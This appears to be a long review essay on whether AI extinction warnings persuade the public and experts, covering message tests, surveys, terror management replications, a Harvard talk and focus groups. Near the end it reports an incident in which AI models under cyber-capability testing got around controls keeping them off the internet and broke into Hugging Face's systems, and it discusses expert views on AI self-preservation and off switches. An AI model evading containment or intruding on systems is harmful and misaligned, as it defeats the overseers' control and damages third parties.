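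Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, used an even weaker method. He gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk and asked whether it had changed their concern. About 79% said it had made them more concerned and 2% said it had made them less concerned. The 2% figure may be the only direct count of people who reacted against an AI warning. But people are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and many will politely say that it did. In addition, 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives.

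Wilson concluded from conversations with sceptics that they lack an understanding of the risks rather than disagree about them. This is the information-deficit model, and his study can't support it because it didn't measure what anyone understood. One of his texts mostly reported that experts were worried, while others explained why AI might be dangerous. If people lacked understanding, the explanations should have raised concern more. On a scale where 3 meant much more concerned, readers rated the change in their concern at 1.52 for the text about experts, 1.24 and 1.36 for two of the explanations, and 1.88 for a story about people gradually losing control. With about 25 readers for each text, these differences could easily be due to chance.

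*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the largest shift. The median estimate of existential risk among an audience at Harvard rose from 50% to 70%, but these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

### Stories with a victim

Trippenbach and colleagues argued that people find extinction hard to grasp because nothing in their own lives resembles it. If so, a concrete story should worry them more than statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of this that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed by AI. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

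In one study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia reported their concern before and after reading one story. All the stories increased concern, but those about an individual increased it by only 0.06 points more than the others, with a standard error of 0.03.

Ward's team attributed 0.04 of the 0.06-point difference to readers finding the individual stories more vivid. The remaining 0.02 could have been chance. (A caption in the same summary describes the individual stories as less vivid, apparently by mistake.) The team also checked whether a story about one person made the risk seem more controllable. This explained almost none of the difference, so efficacy doesn't seem to be why these stories worked better.

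The most effective story was about one person killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed, and it was the only story set in the future. This is slightly encouraging for campaigners, because it suggests that people can worry about a harm that hasn't happened yet. But one person being poisoned is much easier to picture than everyone dying, and a difference of 0.06 points is too small to explain why most people ignore warnings about extinction.

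### A packet of doom in 2026

A more recent test came almost by accident from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks". Between January and May 2026, the researchers randomly assigned Americans to read one of several packets of articles. The choice of words made little or no difference to readers' views.

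Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks, to check that reading could change views in a single session. According to one excerpt, AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people whose answers they analysed became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe.

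Hou and colleagues reported these changes as Bayes factors. For AI's effect on society, the factor was about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. A Bayes factor measures how certain they can be that opinions changed, but not how much they changed. Like Georgiadis, they compared these readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers.

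The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, although the articles warned more directly about this. A psychologically defensive reader might feel worse about AI in general while resisting a warning's central claim. But to avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about loss of control before and after the packet, while they kept the question about AI's effect on society the same. If the second set of questions about loss of control was harder to agree with, it could have hidden a real increase in worry.

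The loss of confidence in safety testing may be reasonable given the articles, but it could be a problem for campaigners because testing is one of the main things the public wants governments to require. Witte's model predicts that readers will become defensive if a warning makes the danger seem greater and the remedy less effective. Viewers of *The Day After* similarly felt less able to prevent a nuclear war after watching it, although they said they were more willing to try.

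The reading tests also offer weak evidence about avoidance. Participants took a short test after each article, and Hou and colleagues excluded those who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. Only 3% of the people given the Doomsday packet failed, compared with about 16% of those given neutral articles about the technology behind chatbots and about 5% of those given neutral ones about recommendation systems. If people had been skipping the frightening passages, more should have failed. However, the questions on the Doomsday packet may have been easier, and participants earned $16.50 for completing the study, whereas at home they could have stopped reading at the headline.

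### How long the concern lasts

None of these studies reports a follow-up survey days or weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. By that estimate, its participants would have ended up at about 17%, not 20.3%.

Polls also suggest that the effects fade. Americans' concern about AI ending the human race fell between April 2023 and late 2024, even though the *Statement on AI Risk* came out in that period. If each warning had a small but lasting effect, concern should have risen as people encountered more of them. But later warnings may have added little to earlier ones, or people may have heard reassuring messages as well. Wilson complained in early 2025 that extinction risk had mostly dropped out of the major media, so people may also have heard fewer warnings than it seemed.

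### Petitions

Almost everything these researchers measured was an opinion. Roniger asked whether people intended to read and talk about AI risk, which is closer to action, but people can state an intention without acting on it. In their earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed one. The text of their article concentrates on whether extinction warnings distract people from other harms, so it doesn't give the petition results.

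This is unfortunate, because comparing people who had read the existential-risk headlines with people who had read nothing would give the most direct evidence on whether AI warnings lead to action. If the headlines had raised concern but not signatures, as the doom message about climate raised sharing but not tree planting, something other than disbelief would have to explain the inaction.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial in March 2026 that focused on action. The lab's director had written in its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The lab then had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, more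 than a quarter of them had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

That is a high rate compared with Fiske's finding that hardly anyone signed petitions about nuclear weapons. But Fiske was describing what people did in everyday life, whereas Social Change Lab gave a petition to people who had just read about AI. The result shows that many people will sign when signing is easy, but it combines everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how many signed because of a warning. If 23% of people would have signed the same petition without reading anything, the warnings persuaded only a few in every hundred.

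The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. Roniger had found that both fear and hope were associated with stronger intentions to learn and talk about the risks. Angry people may be more willing to sign something against a company or a government, while frightened people may want to find out more first. Nuclear activists in the 1980s were also angrier than other people. Both they and the angry people in this trial may have been readier to act for reasons other than anger, such as already distrusting those in charge.

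## AI experts and a Harvard audience: does familiarity with the arguments matter?

AI experts who know the arguments for catastrophic risk are on average more worried than experts who don't, although they may have learned the arguments because they were already worried. At Harvard in 2026, a talk and discussion lasting about an hour led many newcomers, but none of the self-described experts, to raise their estimates of the danger.

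The experiments with headlines and articles mostly did not account for what readers already knew about AI risk. Warnings should persuade newcomers most if the problem is a lack of information, while people with careers in AI should resist most if the problem is psychological defence. People who have already rejected the argument should hardly change their minds.

### What 111 AI experts knew

Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to and that funded the survey.

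Respondents rated how well they knew several terms from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence. This is the idea, raised against Pinker, that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The study's abstract says that 21% had "heard of" it, which is too low because it leaves out respondents who had heard of the term but knew it less well.

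About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that the risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry.

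The first group knew less about AI safety. The better people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they agreed that the risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

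### Is it the knowledge or the job?

Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, could account for most of that correlation. They might have averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged 1.1. Those averages would fit the reported percentages. Safety researchers were also far less likely to call the risks overstated, so these two differences would together give a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other 91%.

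The result on switching AI off holds up slightly better. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. If eight of them were safety researchers and none of those eight trusted the off switch, about 22% of the other 18 did. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

The answers by occupation also suggest that unfamiliarity with the concept isn't what divides these experts. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

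| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated** | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| **We can always turn off AIs that behave badly** | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| **Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs** | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Instrumental convergence is an argument for the third statement, on which the groups barely differ. Half of all respondents agreed with it, including many who didn't know the term. The groups differ much more over whether people could switch such an AI off. That disagreement is about control, not familiarity with the term, since someone can accept that an AI would try to preserve itself and still believe people could switch it off.

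To test whether information changes experts' minds, Field also randomly assigned each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the warnings had any effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change.

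Field suggests that people may be defensive as well as slow to update their beliefs. Some respondents' written comments look more like ordinary disagreement. One complained that the text "extrapolate[d] naively" from a set of data points, and another compared it to the claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons will match human intelligence. A defensive reader would also look for flaws, but these respondents had just read the argument, so they weren't rejecting it out of unfamiliarity.

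### Do careers in AI make people dismiss the danger?

People who build AI have a motive for thinking it safe. In Field's survey, industry staff were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but only about 14 people from industry answered, so this could easily be chance. Industry staff were also less likely than academics to say safety work wastes time.

A much larger survey found no difference between researchers in universities and those in industry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15% of those invited. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% overall and in each group.

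Working for a company doesn't seem to make researchers much more dismissive of AI risk, but academics have careers invested in AI too. Bengio was a professor when, by his own account, he avoided thinking about the danger. Comparing the two groups can't reveal a motive they share. A comparison of working researchers with retired ones who still follow the field would be more useful, because the retired researchers would know about as much but have less to lose.

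Professional interest can also push safety researchers towards alarm, because their work depends on there being a danger. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

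Nanda may be right about his work, or he may have found a reason to keep a job he likes, and he would probably say the same thing either way. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many worked on safety, so we can't infer from the interviews how common such views are inside the companies. The interviews do show that some employees worry about AI and say so despite their employer's interest in it.

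Many AI researchers hold their own version of the deficit model, in which people worry about AI because they don't understand it. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much of people's concern about future AI risks was due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said largely or almost entirely. Field, by contrast, thinks many unconcerned experts haven't read the arguments about AI risk.

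Researchers who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were somewhat more worried. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of power was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. The difference seems far bigger in one of the paper's tables, where 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little.

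The 71% can't be right, because another table in the paper puts the first group's median for that outcome at only 5%. It was probably swapped with the 41% printed for extremely *good* outcomes. If so, the correct figures to compare are 41% and 34%, a modest difference. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think a lot about the subject because it already worries them.

### An evening at Harvard

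*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* avoids part of this problem by asking the same people twice. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appeared at Harvard to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study.

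About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. The median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved only from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| How much they had heard or read before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
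|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A little** | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| **A moderate amount** | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| **A great deal** | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| **Expert level** | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. There were only ten experts, so the 20% who moved down were two people. It is also unclear whether experts differed from those who had heard a great deal. If each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as that group, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten moved up.

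### Three ways to read the Harvard results

The people least familiar with the arguments moved most, as the information-deficit model would predict. But if the arguments persuade people who hear them, those who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates, and Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and people's estimates before the event. Afterwards, the less familiar people tended to give the higher estimates.

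Perhaps the effect of such a talk wears off, or people who read more also come across good counterarguments. Newcomers who choose to attend a lecture with that title may be unusually worried beforehand. With only 15 people in the group, the study could have missed a moderate difference at the start.

The survey provides almost no evidence about career motives, because "expert level" referred to how much people had heard or read about the risk, and respondents weren't asked whether they worked in AI. The ten experts could have included both safety campaigners and engineers. The survey would also have missed people who defend themselves by avoiding the subject, since they wouldn't have attended.

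Reasoned rejection could explain why eight of the ten experts didn't change their estimates, since they had probably weighed the arguments already. But an expert who had long accepted the danger would also have no reason to change their estimate. Kestin and Soares suggest that the two who lowered their estimates may have responded to the counterarguments. Kestin had asked, for example, whether AI systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier designs would have. The survey didn't ask people for their reasons, so we don't know which of these explanations are right.

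### Why the audience may have moved anyway

The audience was far from typical even before Soares spoke. When they arrived, 93% agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk*, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their median risk estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023, although the Harvard respondents had to assume that companies would develop AI largely without interference. Their reactions are a poor guide to how people who ignore AI warnings would respond to the same talk.

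Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to about 22%. Some may have left because they were unconvinced, or because it was late.

There was also no control group, so some people may have changed their answers only because they had thought about the question for longer. The organisers could have dealt with this by asking a random half of the audience for an estimate on arrival and the other half at the end. Nobody would then have answered twice, and the difference between the halves would have shown the effect of the evening.

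Even that design wouldn't rule out answers meant to please Soares, who had just spent an hour with the audience. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Newcomers would be the most likely to go along with him because they had no settled view, so politeness could produce much the same pattern as learning.

Respondents reported their prior familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have decided they had known very little beforehand, while people unmoved by it might have felt they had already known the arguments. This could make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

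### Knowing about AI in general

Knowing how AI works is different from knowing the arguments that it is dangerous, and technical knowledge seems to make people more hopeful. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) found that Americans with low AI literacy were less hopeful about AI than those with high literacy. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Field's more concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

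But experts can be hopeful about AI and still worry about it. Portfolio also reports the latest round of Grace and colleagues' survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of power had risen to 10%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In that poll, 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

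These figures depend on whom researchers count as experts. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, objected that the 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. People who publish there know a great deal about the harms of AI, but may worry about different harms than the researchers surveyed.

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Someone can take a 10% risk of extinction seriously and still name misinformation first, so the centre's headline goes too far in suggesting that researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat. But if even AI researchers rank extinction below other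 worries, the public's low ranking of it needn't come from ignorance of AI.

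## Extinction messages compared with messages about jobs and children

An October 2025 survey asked Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The result is useful for choosing a slogan, but it is weak evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation, which was partly that talk of extinction reminds people of death and makes them defensive.

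Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, Bhambra for the campaign agency Blue State, and Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They list extinction among the possible consequences of AI and want stronger regulation. In their preprint, they warn other campaigners that the message that moved them will not move most people, and suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

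### Three barriers, one of them a defence

The first of the three barriers they name is mortality avoidance, the only one that is a motivated defence. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then triggers defences that lead most of them to dismiss it.

The second barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After a year it can do eight-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain another seven hours each year will predict 22-hour tasks after three years, but after nine doublings it will do 512-hour tasks. A person who makes this mistake will find predictions of very powerful AI far-fetched even if those predictions don't frighten them.

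Explaining exponential growth bias to people may not cure it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias still showed it. But someone who expects AI progress to slow down is making a different forecast, and may understand doubling well.

The third barrier is a lack of personal reference points. The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend it to interest and persuasion. The extension is plausible, but the memory finding doesn't show that people reject information they can't relate to themselves. Films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* provide a reference point for an AI takeover, but they may also make the danger look like fiction.

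### What people searched for

The team also cites how seldom people searched Google for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches peaked when the *Statement on AI Risk* came out, but an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on them.

A small rise in August 2025 coincided with a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. These searches had also risen in April 2023, after reports of a Belgian man's death, and in October 2024, after reports of the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida.

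Google Trends shows searches relative to the busiest moment on the same chart, so a surge in one term makes the others look flat. "AI extinction" is also a campaigners' phrase, and a frightened person might type "will AI kill us" instead.

The trends fit the third barrier fairly well, since a parent can easily imagine losing a child. They fit the first barrier, mortality avoidance, badly, because the stories that drew so many searches were about death. A surge of interest in suicides is somewhat hard to explain if people avoid reminders of death, though people may be able to bear reading about someone else's death but not their own.

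### Terror management theory

Trippenbach and colleagues base their first barrier on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people control the terror of knowing they will die by relying on a cultural worldview, such as a religion or a nation, that gives their lives a meaning beyond survival. Reminders of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly.

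In the standard experiment, researchers ask one group to describe the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses, and what will happen to them as they die. Another group writes about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. Both groups then usually do an unrelated task, to create a delay, before rating one essay that praises their country and another that criticises it (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023, *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects*). The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more than the other group does.

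This experiment tests whether people cling to their values after encountering information about death, not whether they reject the information. Their response to an AI warning would therefore depend on what those values were. A reader who believes in technological progress might dismiss the warning, while one whose religion teaches that people shouldn't play God might become more hostile to AI. So even if the theory is right, extinction messages could mobilise some people through the same process that makes others dismiss them.

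### Many Labs 4 and other replications

The experiment also has a poor replication record. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, was the largest attempt to repeat it, with 21 American laboratories and more than 2,200 participants. It tested whether expert advice made a 1994 study by Greenberg and his colleagues more likely to replicate. The team randomly assigned about half of the laboratories to design their own version without expert help, while the others followed a procedure the team had developed with several of the original researchers. Neither group reproduced the original result.

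According to Lakens (2022), the main published analysis covered 1,550 people at 17 laboratories. Those who had thought about death favoured the pro-American side by 0.07 standard deviations more than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be from −0.03 to 0.17.

Pyszczynski and two other psychologists objected that the team had broken its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at every laboratory. They found the effect when they analysed only the laboratories that met this requirement. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then tried 45 defensible ways of deciding which participants to include, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*. Of these analyses, 43 favoured no effect and the other two only weakly favoured an effect. Pyszczynski's preferred analyses kept 225 to 699 people, too few to settle the question.

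Klein and colleagues cautioned that their result doesn't prove the effect doesn't exist. They collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study then. Perhaps reminders of death affect people's patriotism only in some political climates. But Treger and colleagues also failed to find the effect in a separate set of experiments.

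Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, later tested a narrower question, whether writing about death makes people think of death. More than 3,400 students took part at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. After writing about death or dental pain, some students filled in the missing letters of words such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Six of the words could relate to death, and students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more of them that way than those who had written about dental pain. So the writing task does make people think of death, at least slightly, but the researchers didn't test whether this made anyone defend their worldview.

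The timing of thoughts about death is stronger evidence against the idea of mortality avoidance. Many terror management researchers expect people to push these thoughts out of mind at first, so that they return only after a delay. Rife and colleagues instead found that thoughts of death were strongest immediately after the task and weaker after students had read an article about a hotel. That looks more like ordinary forgetting than suppression. However, the students took part during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they may already have been thinking about death.

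Reviews of terror management research disagree about how much of it to believe. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) found no evidence of an effect after correcting for the tendency to publish only successful experiments. *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, which covers more than 600 studies, reports that different corrections give conflicting answers, and that some of the effects are probably real but many may be spurious. It recommends that future researchers assume a correlation of 0.18 between being reminded of death and the response the theory predicts.

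With an effect of that size, if each person reminded of death were paired at random with someone who was not, the person reminded would show the stronger response in about 60 of 100 pairs. An experiment with 32 people, the number Rife and colleagues give for the theory's first test, would detect the effect only about one time in six. Even this more favourable estimate is too small to support the claim that *most* people will dismiss a message because it mentions death.

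Other evidence counts against that claim. Tannenbaum's review of fear appeals found that mentioning death didn't produce the defensive pattern that terror management theory predicts. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of terror management in responses to AI warnings, and they call their use of the theory "inferential".

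### How the message test worked

The team surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

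This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as the strongest, subtract the number of times they chose it as the weakest, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared ten times and people chose it as the strongest five times and the weakest twice, it would score (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or +0.3. In this survey each message would have appeared about 3,500 times.

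Best-worst scaling has an advantage over asking people to rate messages one at a time, because it makes them choose between messages. Many people would otherwise call all 18 important.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

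Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower a theme's average considerably. This happened in the mental health theme, where a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real did very badly. Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report a similar problem with existential risk, but three messages are a small sample of the ways to warn people about extinction.

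### Why a low score doesn't mean no effect

Best-worst scores compare the messages only with one another. Every question adds one "strongest" vote and one "weakest" vote, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Some will score below zero even if every message makes people more likely to act.

In the invented example below, Ann and Bob see the same four messages. Without any message, Ann would have a 10% chance of signing a petition and Bob would have no chance.

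| Message | Ann's chance of signing | Bob's chance of signing | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | 30% | 6% | +1 |
| **Children** | 28% | 4% | 0 |
| **Weapons** | 27% | 2% | 0 |
| **Extinction** | 26% | 0% | −1 |

Ann and Bob both choose jobs as the strongest message and extinction as the weakest, so the survey can't distinguish them. But the extinction message would more than double Ann's chance of signing and leave Bob's unchanged. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test can show that people judge it *less* effective than jobs, but it could still move some of them, as it would Ann.

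People may also misjudge their own motives. The survey gave respondents no petition to sign, and they may have picked the messages they found most convincing or agreed with most.

### Death, improbability and distance

Existential risk may have ranked low because people defended themselves against thoughts of death, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, but they may also have found extinction improbable or too distant to be urgent. All three explanations predict that extinction will rank below jobs.

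There is good evidence that people think extinction from AI is less likely than more ordinary harms. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked AI experts and registered US voters to rate 18 possible harms from AI. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but considerably worse if they happened. The voters thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did. If voters were in denial about the danger, they should have rated it less likely than the experts did, though the experts may have had their own motives for playing it down.

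Improbability alone may not explain the ranking. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will take her job, which would cost her $100,000. Her expected loss is $40,000. If she values her life at $10 million, any risk of extinction above 0.4% is a larger expected loss. If she puts that risk at 2% and still cares more about her job, she is underweighting the size of the disaster.

A person who responds to a warning about jobs but not to one about extinction may be defending herself against the thought of extinction, but there are more ordinary explanations. She may believe that a petition could protect jobs but not prevent extinction. She may expect to lose her job next year and care less about what happens in 30 years. Hardly anyone calculates expected losses before answering a survey.

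Of the messages in the survey, those about weapons come closest to testing death anxiety. Weapons of mass destruction are an obvious reminder of death, so if such reminders made people defensive, these messages should have scored about as low as the ones on extinction. Instead they scored higher than messages about inequality, which needn't mention death. They appealed most to Trump voters and to the oldest respondents, who have the most reason to think about dying. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the scores. That explanation is reasonable, but it means a familiar danger can motivate people even when it is deadly.

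A better survey would vary death and distance in time separately. One message might warn that faulty AI advice will kill hospital patients this year, and another that in 30 years AI will run every government without harming anyone. Others would describe a distant danger that kills people and an immediate one that doesn't. Both deadly messages should rank low if death anxiety is the problem, and both distant ones should if distance is. Researchers would also need to ask people how likely they found each event, because distant dangers often sound less plausible.

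### Their answer to *The Day After*

Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After* among films that have mobilised the public, which is awkward for them because it showed Americans their own deaths in a nuclear war. They reply in a footnote that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. Bombs had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions remembered the Second World War, so campaigners could connect the danger to something people knew.

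They probably credit the film with too much influence, since surveys at the time found it barely changed people's views on nuclear arms. The reply also overstates how personal the danger was. Most Americans under 40 had no memory of the war, and nobody had bombed the Midwest, where the film is set.

More importantly, the reply relies entirely on the third barrier, unfamiliarity. If people can engage with a film about mass death because it resembles something familiar, then a reminder of death isn't enough to make them turn away. On this account, unfamiliarity limits the effect of AI warnings, and terror management theory adds little to the explanation.

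### The practical case for jobs and children

The team's strongest argument is that a campaign with money for one advertisement needs to know which message works best, and a ranking is the right evidence for that, whatever the reason extinction came last. The pattern held across most groups, and a message's theme mattered more than whether it used a story, an appeal to consensus or a plain statement of risk. By the time the team wrote, several years of prominent warnings about extinction had also failed to produce a mass movement.

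Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help with more dangerous systems. They admit that governments might instead respond only with age limits or parental controls.

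Jobs, the top-ranked theme, may be a particularly uncertain way to build support for controlling AI. People in the team's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Those who did demand help might be satisfied with a law that paid for retraining, which would do nothing to keep an AI system under control.

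## Focus groups before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, warnings from the heads of AI companies failed to convince conservatives in a set of focus groups that AI could cause a catastrophe. In August, similar groups found the danger plausible after hearing about a real incident. This suggests that many people who dismiss AI warnings would take the danger seriously if they had better evidence, but the groups were small and the researchers changed several things at once.

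The incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and said that no human had directed the dangerous actions.

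### How the dial tests worked

Engagious, an American firm that tests political and business messages, ran the focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women reacted to a script about AI risk.

In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial or move an on-screen slider to show what they think of it from moment to moment. If the average reading is 60 while the speaker describes job losses and falls to 40 when he quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the researchers know which line to rewrite. Engagious has run its tests online since 2020, so it can put people from different parts of the country in the same group.

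The October 2025 survey asked people to choose between short messages. Engagious tested a longer argument, which started with problems people already worry about, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophe and finally to government safeguards. The firm rewrote the script between the two rounds.

| | 28 and 29 July | 13 and 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason to fear a catastrophe** | Warnings by Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei | An account of the Hugging Face incident |
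| **One of the present-day harms** | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanising |
| **Science fiction** | Not openly acknowledged | The script admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood |
| **Liberals' reaction to the catastrophe argument** | Fairly convinced | Found the danger plausible |
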